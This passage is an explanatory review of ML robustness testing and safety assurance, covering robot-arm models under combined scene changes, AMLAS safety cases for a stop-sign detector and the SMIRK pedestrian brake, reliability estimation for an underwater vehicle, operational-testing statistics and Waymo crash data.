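Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-X*, tested this limit with new tasks and 2,520 demonstrations recorded by people using virtual-reality controllers. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 29.0% of the easiest tests after fine-tuning on these demonstrations, compared with 0.9% after fine-tuning on the LIBERO-Plus data. The researchers attribute the difference to more varied movements. However, their demonstrations also came from scenes much like the test scenes, which gave the model fine-tuned on them a considerable advantage. Still, the LIBERO-Plus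 data, 20,000 altered copies of old tasks, did not prepare the model for new ones.

### Several changes at once

Real scenes often change in more than one way. A robot moved to another room may have a new background and a new camera position on the same day. Suppose s₀ is the success rate with no change, s_A and s_B are the rates with one change each, and s_AB is the rate with both. If change A removes the same fraction of successes whether or not B is present, then

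s_AB = s_A · s_B / s₀.

Fei and colleagues tested all 15 pairs of six conditions on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts for each. The conference version gives the success rates, and the expected rates below come from the formula with s₀ = 97.1%:

| Changes | First alone | Second alone | Both, expected | Both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8% | 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Background and noise | 85.8% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
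| Light and camera | 82.1% | 57.3% | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Robot's start and noise | 39.1% | 71.5% | 28.8% | 22.2% |
| Layout and light | 71.8% | 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% |

Testing each condition alone can overstate robustness because the losses from different conditions combine, and the conditions also interact. A robot that succeeds 86% of the time with a new background and 57% with a moved camera would succeed only 51% of the time with both if the conditions did not interact. The interaction lowers that rate by another 13 percentage points.

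Fei and colleagues measure the interaction with a quantity that simplifies to

Δ = (s₀ · s_AB − s_A · s_B) / (s₀ + s_A + s_B + s_AB)².

The interaction is zero when the formula for independent changes holds and negative when a pair of changes does more damage than the formula predicts. For background and camera it is −0.016. All 15 pairs did worse than predicted, 12 of them significantly at the 5% level. Five remain significant after a strict correction for running 15 tests, so the evidence for an interaction is strong overall but weak for some pairs, such as layout and light.

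Images of the model's attention show that, in the original scene, it focused on the drawer it had to open. Its attention scattered when the background changed, and missed the drawer when noise was added as well. This plausibly explains the interaction, though the evidence is a few examples.

Wang and colleagues combined more than two changes in LIBERO-X by adding them cumulatively. π0.5, the best of their five models, succeeded in 65.2% of tests with slightly moved objects and 53.2% with larger movements. Its success rate fell to 36.0% when they also rearranged the scene, 24.1% when they then introduced unfamiliar or confusing objects, and 18.0% when they also reworded the instructions. They had first fine-tuned all the models on their varied demonstrations, so narrow training data alone does not explain the drop. Six conditions allow 57 combinations of two or more, and a safety requirement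 may cover many more.

### Models tested in 2026

Several models tested on LIBERO-Plus in 2026 are much more robust than the original ten, though unevenly. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) report that π0.5 scored 70.6% with a moved camera and 75.1% with a changed starting position. Its predecessor π0 had scored 13.8% and 6.0% on LIBERO-Plus.

The six models' scores in that study spanned 1.6 points on ordinary LIBERO tasks, 14.6 points on the altered scenes and 31.1 points on paraphrased instructions. GR00T-N1.7 scored 97.9% on ordinary tasks, slightly above π0.5's 96.5%, but only 38.4% with a changed starting position.

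*ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% over all seven conditions for a model that also learns to predict how a scene will change. The model reached 96.2% when starting positions changed, but moved cameras and large rearrangements remain a problem. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than two points when light, background or noise changed, but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

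Chen and colleagues also tested faults outside the images, such as delayed commands and errors in the arm's reported position. Across 22 kinds of change, the success rates of seven models fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. With delayed commands, the models kept 48% of their normal success rate on average, a weakness that would not show up in tests on altered images. Some of the losses are hard to interpret. One model kept about 68% of its normal success rate at all three strengths of motion blur. Since the loss did not grow with the blur, it may partly reflect something else in the test.

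### Tests on physical robots

A simulated test is useful only if physical robots have similar trouble. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) checked this by running a small model called ACT on a real arm, with five tasks under seven conditions, 20 times each. Simulation predicted the actual success rates only moderately well (R² = 0.49, where 1 is a perfect fit). It predicted relative losses better. The share of normal performance that remained under each condition differed by 12.3 percentage points on average between simulation and reality. That is close enough to find serious weaknesses but not to support a precise failure rate. The real-arm tests also did not vary camera position, one of the most damaging conditions in LIBERO-Plus.

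The conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* also tests a physical robot on picking up cookies. Its success rate fell from 66.7% to 26.7% with either a changed background or a moved camera, and to 40.0% with a changed starting position. In simulation, changing the background had been the least harmful condition. Judging by the rates, there were probably only about 15 attempts per condition, so more attempts could easily change the ranking, but the results give no reason to think that real scenes are easier than simulated ones.

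Developers have also begun to test remedies on physical robots. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes a model trained on demonstrations from five camera positions. The researchers tested it with repositioned cameras and with a camera that a person held and moved during the task. They attributed its failures mainly to objects at the edge of the picture, movements beyond the arm's reach, and the arm blocking the camera's view.

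## A stop-sign detector and a pedestrian brake argued safe

A robot arm that succeeds in 80% of altered scenes might be good enough for a laboratory but far too unreliable for a factory. To judge whether a test score is good enough, somebody has to say how well the robot must perform and why the tests resemble the place where it will work. In safety-critical industries such as nuclear power, rail and aerospace, developers make this argument in a safety case.

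In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method they developed at the University of York for writing safety cases for machine-learnt components. It has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers carry out the engineering work and then fill in a template for one part of the argument. The resulting argument is a tree in which a broad claim at the top splits into narrower claims, until each one rests on a piece of evidence such as a test report. Labels beside the claims state their assumptions.

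### Requirements for the car and for the model

Paterson and colleagues explain AMLAS with the example of a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. They did not build the car or train its detector, so the numbers only illustrate how an argument would go.

The engineers start with the vehicle. They decide how many stop signs it may miss in a given distance, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and estimate how many it will meet. Suppose it may miss one sign in 10,000 miles and passes 500 signs in that distance (these numbers are invented). It may then miss one sign in 500. The camera captures each sign in many frames as the car approaches, so the engineers also work out how many of those frames the detector has to get right, and how far away the car must be when it recognises the sign if it is to stop without braking hard. In the example, they arrive at three requirements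 for the detector:

- It must detect any stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- In each frame, the chance of reporting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1%, because a car that stops for no reason may cause a collision from behind.
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The developers then translate these into a requirement on mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are right, and recall is the share of real signs it finds. If the detector reports signs at lower confidence, recall rises but precision usually falls. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall. A report counts as right only if its box overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union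 (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The model must have a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A further requirement extends this to all the conditions in a table:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
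| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

### Collecting the data

The developers next write requirements for the data. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs found on UK roads. The dataset must contain equal numbers of each sign and cover every viable combination of conditions. The photographs in the example come from Germany, so the developers must remove signs that UK roads do not have. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

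The developers train many candidate models on the development data and use separate internal test data to choose between them. If several models pass, the developers weigh missed signs against false reports and record the reasons for their choice.

The chosen model is then tested on verification data, which a separate team has collected to make it fail. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, insist on hiding these images from the developers, who could otherwise find a model that handles these images but fails on similar ones. In the stop-sign example, the verification team adds images from the extremes of the table and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. When it cannot get real photographs of these cases, it alters existing ones.

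### The argument as six premises

Condensed into premises, the argument for using the detector is:

1. A detector that meets the three vehicle requirements makes the car acceptably safe at stop signs.
2. A model with a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in the listed conditions meets those requirements.
3. The table lists the conditions that matter, and the data cover them and their combinations.
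4. The synthetic images are close enough to real ones for training and testing.
5. The model scores at least 0.90 on the verification data, including in any fog the car would normally meet.
6. The model behaves in the car as it did in the tests, and monitoring will reveal any change that undermines the argument.

Therefore, the detector is safe enough to use in the stated environment.

AMLAS treats premise 1 as an explicit assumption because it belongs to the safety case for the whole vehicle. Each of the other premises could be false.

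### What a score of 0.90 allows

Premise 2 links the model's score to performance on the road, but a passing score doesn't guarantee that the vehicle requirement is met. Suppose the detector finds 90% of stop-sign images, never finds the other 10% and makes no false reports. Precision is then 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 beyond it, which gives an average precision of 0.90. The model passes even though it misses one frame in ten, twice what the vehicle requirement allows.

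The average can also hide misses that cluster on particular signs. With 100 signs and 40 frames of each, two models could each miss 200 of the 4,000 frames and make no false reports. One misses two frames of every sign, so the car still recognises all of them. The other misses all 40 frames of five signs, perhaps because branches partly cover them, and the car drives past all five. Both models have an average precision of 0.95, but the second car misses one sign in 20, 25 times the invented limit of one in 500. The vehicle requirement rules out the second model if "any stop sign" means each sign separately.

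IoU is also a poor measure of a sign's distance along the road, because it only compares boxes in the image. If the car judges distance by apparent size, and the detector draws a box 18 pixels wide around a sign that is 20 pixels wide and 80 metres away, the car will estimate the distance as 89 metres. The IoU is (18 × 18) / (20 × 20) = 0.81, well above the common pass mark of 0.5, even though the estimate is nine metres too long.

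Paterson and colleagues require the developers to show that a model scoring 0.90 meets all three vehicle requirements, for instance by calculating real distances from the development images. They also list how to choose precise metrics for safety requirements among AMLAS's open questions. The developers could avoid much of this difficulty by testing the vehicle requirements directly on each sign, as well as calculating the average.

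### 1,728 combinations

The table of conditions has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Even ten stop-sign images per combination would total 17,280, many of them showing situations that photographers rarely encounter.

Premise 3 requires the data to cover combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately. In the example, the developers notice that heavy rain is scarce and add more of it, which corrects a shortage in one row of the table. The dataset could still contain plenty of heavy rain and plenty of damaged signs but no damaged signs in heavy rain. The developers also can't safely estimate the effect of a combination from the effects of its parts. When Fei and colleagues tested a robot arm under 15 pairs of changes, it did worse on every pair than expected from the losses under each change alone.

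Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems. In their example, 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. They instead ask developers to find the gaps in coverage and explain why these do not matter. This makes the gaps visible to a reviewer, but it is hard to explain why a gap is harmless without knowing how the model behaves there.

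To run fewer tests, testers often cover every pair of values instead of every combination. The stop-sign table contains 183 such pairs, and each test covers 15, so a few dozen tests can be enough. But they might not include a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, which combines three conditions.

The table may be incomplete. For example, it omits snow and a dirty lens. Paterson and colleagues offer it only as a set of potential conditions and say that the safety argument must justify the final list.

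### Synthetic rain in training and verification

The example uses altered images both to make up for the shortage of heavy rain in the data and to supply difficult cases for verification. If the same software produces both sets, a flaw in that software can go undetected in both.

Suppose the software draws falling rain but not the drops on the windscreen. The model learns to read signs through streaks and passes a test that shows rain only as streaks, so it first encounters drops when it is used on the road. Keeping the two teams apart does not prevent this, because even if they never share an image, both use images from the same program. In the snow experiments by Robey and colleagues, training on generated snow helped less than half as much when the generator had learnt from a different program's snow.

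Hawkins and colleagues require developers to identify the gaps between a simulation and the real world and to show that these gaps do not materially affect safety. They add that a simulator may need its own approval process. For premise 4, the most direct evidence would be even a few real photographs of heavy rain that the verification team keeps for itself. If the team has to use synthetic images, it can at least make them with different software.

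### Fog level 0.5 in metres of visibility

To support premise 5, Paterson and colleagues propose using DeepCert to find the level of fog at which the model fails. In their illustrative curve, the model's score drops below 0.90 once the fog level ε exceeds 0.5. They write that the developers may argue that the robustness requirement is met if the car would not normally encounter fog above that level.

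A fog level is a setting in an image formula, however, and has to be converted into something a driver or a weather station could recognise. In the standard model of how fog scatters light, light from an object fades with distance and the glow of the fog replaces it. The share replaced over a distance of d metres is

ε = 1 − e^(−βd),

where β measures the density of the fog. Visibility, the distance at which a dark object against the sky loses all but 2% of its contrast, is about 3.9/β. For a sign at 80 metres and ε = 0.5,

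β = ln(2) / 80 ≈ 0.0087 per metre,

so visibility is 3.9 / 0.0087, or about 450 metres.

Paterson and colleagues do not make this conversion, and their curve does not come from a real detector. The calculation therefore illustrates what such a claim would mean on the road, but does not measure any model's performance. It also assumes uniform fog in daylight.

Meteorologists usually speak of fog when visibility is below 1,000 metres, and it is often much denser than 450:

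| Visibility | Fog level for a sign at 80 m | Distance at which the level is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.27 | 178 m |
| 450 m | 0.50 | 80 m |
| 200 m | 0.79 | 36 m |
| 100 m | 0.96 | 18 m |

On the illustrative curve, when visibility is 200 metres, the detector would reach its required score only within 36 metres of the sign. A car at 50 km/h, braking gently at 3 m/s², needs 32 metres to stop. At 70 km/h it needs 63 metres, so it would have to brake hard to avoid running past the sign.

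This conversion is in the spirit of AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues write that a proven value of ε is meaningful only once it is translated into terms that matter in the application. A claim that gives only "level 0.5" does not yet meet that standard.

### Retraining, proof or a narrower claim

Developers who find that their detector fails in dense fog have several options under AMLAS. One is to return to an earlier stage, collect more foggy images and train another model. This kind of repetition is a normal part of AMLAS. But once the developers know which verification images the detector failed on, success on those images is no longer independent evidence, and they need new ones.

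They can also try formal verification, although Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that current methods do not scale to many networks used in industry. A detector also has to draw accurate boxes, and Paterson and colleagues suggest a separate method for this that covers small variations in the input.

Or they can narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude fog with visibility below 450 metres, provided the car can recognise such fog and respond safely. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector whose developers assumed daylight. The car measures the light and hands control to a driver when it gets too dark. Doing the same for fog would require a sensor that can tell 400 metres of visibility from 500, and a driver who is ready to take over.

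Premise 6 depends on this kind of monitoring, and on the model still working properly after it is moved to the car. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the model that stores its parameters less precisely, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on the car's own hardware. Some problems appear only in use. Paterson and colleagues mention a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, for which AMLAS had guided the safety case. Once the system was in use, the team had to revisit its original hazard analysis because the system could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard nobody had identified during design.

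### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

The stop-sign example has no trained model. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, none of whom invented AMLAS, applied it to a working system called SMIRK, which makes emergency stops for pedestrians but operates only in a driving simulator. They published the code, the images and the complete safety case.

SMIRK's radar looks for objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a network called YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million parameters, searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a run-time monitor checks whether the object resembles the training data, and simple rules reject physical impossibilities such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

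The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects an object if the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004. The monitor is meant to prevent "ghost braking", when the car brakes for something that is not a person. Borg and colleagues were especially concerned about this because a driver can brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses but cannot counteract an emergency stop.

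They chose a very small ODD: a single-lane country road with no other traffic, at most one upright pedestrian, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, and a top speed of 70 km/h. Each of the simulator's eight human figures walks or runs in 616 scenarios. Three figures supplied the development data and two the internal test data. The other three, a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, appeared only in the verification data, which was used for the final test. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the model ran that test.

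These are the main requirements and the results on the verification data. Each percentage is a share of all images at that distance, including the few without a pedestrian.

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | Model with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
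| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements.

The limit on misses in five-frame sequences guards against clusters of misses that an average can hide, but Borg and colleagues give two versions of it. Their written requirement allows 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, while their results tables allow 3%. One of the figures may be a slip. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences fail, so the system passes only under the looser limit.

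### The monitor and the construction worker

The safety case depends on the monitor, because without it the model makes twice as many false detections as the requirements allow. Within 80 metres, the monitor cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, or nine extra misses for each false detection removed.

Nearly all the extra misses involved one figure. These are the misses at all distances, out of roughly 67,600 images of each person:

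| Figure | Misses, model alone | Misses, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome subgroup and show that SMIRK meets its main requirements for them. Most of the children it missed were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply. It missed the construction worker at a much shorter distance from the car.

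Borg and colleagues do not calculate a miss rate for the worker within 50 metres, but it can be estimated from their other numbers. With the monitor, there were 2,927 misses within that distance. The child accounts for 249 of them and the businesswoman for at most 87, which leaves at least 2,591 for the worker. The three pedestrian figures followed the same scenarios, so each should appear in about 29,000 images at this range. The worker's miss rate is therefore about 9%, above the 7% limit that the system meets on average. A separate requirement is that SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance.

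The likely explanation is the worker's clothing, since the three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes. The monitor is supposed to reject objects that look unfamiliar, and it apparently does so even when the object is a person. SMIRK makes this worse by ignoring any object the monitor has rejected for the rest of the encounter, so a single mistake can lead to a long run of misses.

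Tests of the whole system did not reveal the problem. Borg and colleagues ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, and SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all of them. Only four involved the construction worker, too few to reveal a fault that affects a small share of encounters. SMIRK avoided a collision in 23 scenarios. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before hitting them. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed from 16 metres per second when it hit them.

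Borg and colleagues selected the 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations. They describe the set as covering every pair of values, but 25 scenarios cannot cover the 30 pairs formed by the six figures and five directions of movement alone. Only one scenario has a pedestrian heading straight towards the car, and it has the worst collision.

### The limits of the SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues argue that the machine-learnt part of SMIRK is safe within its ODD. They do not claim that it would be safe in a real car, and warn that nobody should ever use it in one. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to real roads.

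One limitation they stress is the lack of variety in objects other than pedestrians. The simulator contains only what somebody puts in it, so the evidence that the monitor prevents ghost braking comes from tests with cubes, pyramids and other simple shapes. A real country road has animals, bins and fence posts. The radar is also simplified, with one signature for all human figures and another for all the shapes.

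The same simulator produced the training images, the verification images and the tests of the complete system. This is acceptable for SMIRK because it also operates in that simulator. Anyone who moved the system to a real car would have to defend premise 4 of the stop-sign argument from the beginning.

The monitor would need more work as well. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not distinguish simple shapes from people. Borg and colleagues therefore made it examine only the detected object. That suits rejecting cones, but a car that must recognise when it has left a clear-weather ODD would probably need a second monitor for the whole scene. Borg and colleagues also switch the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results are unreliable.

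### Standards and the EU AI Act

The main standard for this kind of failure in cars is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot see well enough. Borg and colleagues worked from a draft, and ISO published the full standard in 2022. They describe a process in which developers identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the known ones, search for unknown ones, and repeat until the remaining risk falls to a level that the developers have to define and defend as acceptable.

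ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Much like AMLAS, it covers safety requirements, data, testing and the safety argument, and Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. It also leaves the developer to set the required level of performance.

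The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. It began with a technical report that gives an overview (ISO, 2021), followed by a standard on formal methods (ISO, 2023). The third part, on statistical methods, is the closest to the tests in the stop-sign example. The draft (ISO, 2025) requires developers to specify the alterations that a network should withstand, set thresholds and justify them. They must test each alteration separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. After deployment, they must regularly collect representative data and check the network against the same thresholds. According to ISO, voting on the draft closed in April 2026, so developers should check whether the final text has changed.

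Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings. The article sets no minimum score. It does not apply directly to a stop-sign detector in an ordinary car, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. The European Commission must, however, take the article's requirements into account when it makes rules under those laws. For many other high-risk systems, the requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

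None of these documents gives a number a detector must reach, so developers have to find one elsewhere. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93% from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in the simulator that it was suitable.

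## An underwater vehicle and its probability of failure

SMIRK's requirements are percentages of simulated images, but the operator of a real machine needs to know how often its model will fail in use. That depends on the operational profile, which is how likely different inputs are to occur. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines the profile with the results of robustness tests to estimate a probability of failure. Its main case study is a simulated underwater inspection vehicle.

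### Adding up failures over cells

The method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells. The probability that the model misclassifies the next input is then

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell that the model misclassifies.

Suppose an underwater vehicle has to recognise its docking cage. Here are three broad cells in place of many small ones, with invented numbers:

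| Water | Probability in use | Share misclassified | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.900 | 0.0001 | 0.000090 |
| Cloudy | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000099 |
| Full of stirred-up silt | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.000500 |
| All | 1 | | 0.000689 |

The model's probability of failure, λ, is about 1 in 1,450 per image. Silt appears in only one image in 1,000 but accounts for 73% of the failures. Halving the error rate in clear water would lower λ by about 7%, while halving it in silt would lower λ by 36%.

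The result is just as sensitive to the profile. If silt appeared in 1% of images, and clear water in correspondingly fewer, λ would rise to 0.0052 and the same model would fail seven and a half times as often.

### Estimating the numbers for each cell

Dong and colleagues explain the procedure with a toy problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes.

1. *Choose the cells.* They measure how close together points of different classes come, and make the cells small enough that each should contain only one class. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
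2. *Estimate the profile.* Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump of probability on every data point and adds the bumps together, so cells in crowded areas get a higher probability.
3. *Estimate the errors.* They run the model on random points in each cell and compare its answers with the cell's correct label. The label comes from the data points in the cell. If there are none, they use the answer that the model gives most often there. If the data points in a cell have different labels, they count the whole cell as misclassified.
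4. *Combine.* They multiply, add up, and use the uncertainty in each estimate to calculate an upper limit on λ.

The estimate of λ was 0.49%. A plain average over the cells gives 0.30%, which is lower because the model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where the data points are also densest.

The model's error rate on test data was 1.80%, nearly four times the estimate of λ. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes its data do, the two figures estimate the same thing. The rule for empty cells may explain part of the gap. It treats the model's most common answer in an empty cell as correct, so when the model misclassifies the whole cell, the method records no errors there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption if the model does very badly in some regions.

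They report an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate. Their formula gives this limit only if the values they list as variances are actually standard deviations. If the values are variances, the limit is about 0.88%.

### From points to photographs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A 32 × 32 colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and splitting the range of each in half would produce more than 10^900 cells.

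For images, Dong and colleagues therefore examine only the cells around images they already have. They compress each image to a few numbers with a variational autoencoder, a variant of the network in SMIRK's monitor, and estimate the profile from the compressed versions. They then add random pixel changes to a sample of the rebuilt images and take a weighted average of the error rates. These are their estimates for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for CIFAR-10:

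| Dataset | Training | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training does better on test error, but adversarial training does better on λ. The better choice depends on the images the camera will produce. The method treats all pixel changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range as equally likely, which amounts to heavy random noise. For a camera with less noise, the 31.5% estimate is probably too pessimistic.

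The MNIST estimate for ordinary training is a fiftieth of the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute low values on this dataset to a very uneven profile that gives most of the weight to a few typical-looking digits. The sample also had 70,000 cells, equal to the number of images in the whole dataset, and the model had trained on 60,000 of those images.

A further check used a medical model that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients from only 11 inputs. The method's estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 random samples. This supports the arithmetic for problems with few dimensions, but provides little evidence about images.

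### The vehicle in the simulated tank

The underwater vehicle follows a set route, inspects objects such as pipes, keeps a safe distance from them and docks in a cage. A YOLOv3 network has to recognise six kinds of object in its camera images. Dong and colleagues trained the network on images from a large simulated pool and ran the missions in a simulated copy of their laboratory's wave tank.

They first traced how a mistake by the network could cause harm. If the network misclassifies an object, for example, the path planner may steer too close, and the vehicle may hit the object. They then used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to link the network's probability of failure to the probability of such an accident.

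To estimate λ, they compressed each image from 196,608 numbers to eight. Adversarial training lowered the estimate but also reduced the network's mean average precision from 0.917 to 0.854, and its average precision on the docking cage from 0.911 to 0.715. They plotted λ against the number of cells sampled but gave no single figure for it.

The paper also does not set a maximum acceptable λ. It suggests basing one on the record of human divers and remote operators, but says that such data may not exist and urges the industry to collect them. The case study therefore shows how the procedure works, but not that the vehicle is reliable enough. It also covers only classification, while a real vehicle must locate objects, detect them in time and track them.

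The team repeated the exercise with a physical wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut its mean average precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make the robot less reliable overall.

### How the assumptions can fail

The method needs every cell to have one correct label. Dong and colleagues estimate the safe cell size from existing data, but new data may include two objects of different classes that look more alike than any such pair seen so far. They recommend repeating the estimate as labelled data accumulate.

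It also needs data that follow the operational profile. Developers often collect equal numbers of each class so that the model learns them all, which overrepresents rare objects. Dong and colleagues propose reweighting the data using expert knowledge or records from similar products. In the docking example, if an expert estimated silt at 0.1% when the true figure was 1%, the answer would still be badly wrong.

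Compression makes the number of dimensions workable, but it can discard information about important operating conditions. The autoencoder for the underwater vehicle kept the objects and blurred the backgrounds. If silt shows up mainly in the background, silty and clear water may look the same in the compressed images. Each cell also covers only small pixel changes, so the estimate accounts for fog or silt only if the collected images include them.

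Finally, the uncertainty calculation treats errors in different cells as independent. An engineer who underestimates how often silt occurs will underestimate it in every silty cell, so the true uncertainty can be much larger than the calculated one.

### Counting tests without a failure

A more direct approach is to test the model on inputs drawn at random from actual use. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

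n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A model must pass about 30,000 tests in a row to show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. If it fails one test, it needs about 47,000 tests in total.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a model with a failure probability above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the model being tested has a 95% chance of being good enough.

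Developers cannot reach 30,000 tests by making 100 hazy copies of each of 300 photographs. Suppose a sign-reading model always misreads one design that makes up 0.5% of signs. The chance that 300 random photographs include none of that design is 0.995³⁰⁰ = 22%. Copying the photographs leaves this chance at 22%, whereas 30,000 separate photographs would almost certainly include the design. If the model's answer never varies between copies of a photograph, the 30,000 images count as only 300 tests, which support a failure probability of 1%. The copies do help estimate λᵢ, the error rate close to each photograph.

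Successive video frames have the same problem. Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first appears, so they can treat the inputs as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) instead allows for dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability that a test fails when the one before it failed.

### 275 million miles

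*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

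The task becomes harder if deaths do occur. Estimating a rate of this size to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, to collect. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish a car's fatality rate before it goes on sale. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to establish an injury rate.

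Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

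The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because so small a count can vary by chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still large.

The total is close to 275 million miles, but it does not settle the question about deaths, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes, so it does not publish one.

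### Criticism of the crash comparisons

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. For instance, Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, while many human crashes never reach the police. Waymo corrects for this by assuming 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, so the correction alone cannot account for the result.

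The comparison group includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that also compared its cars with newer ones. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than newer cars and 92% fewer than cars in general.

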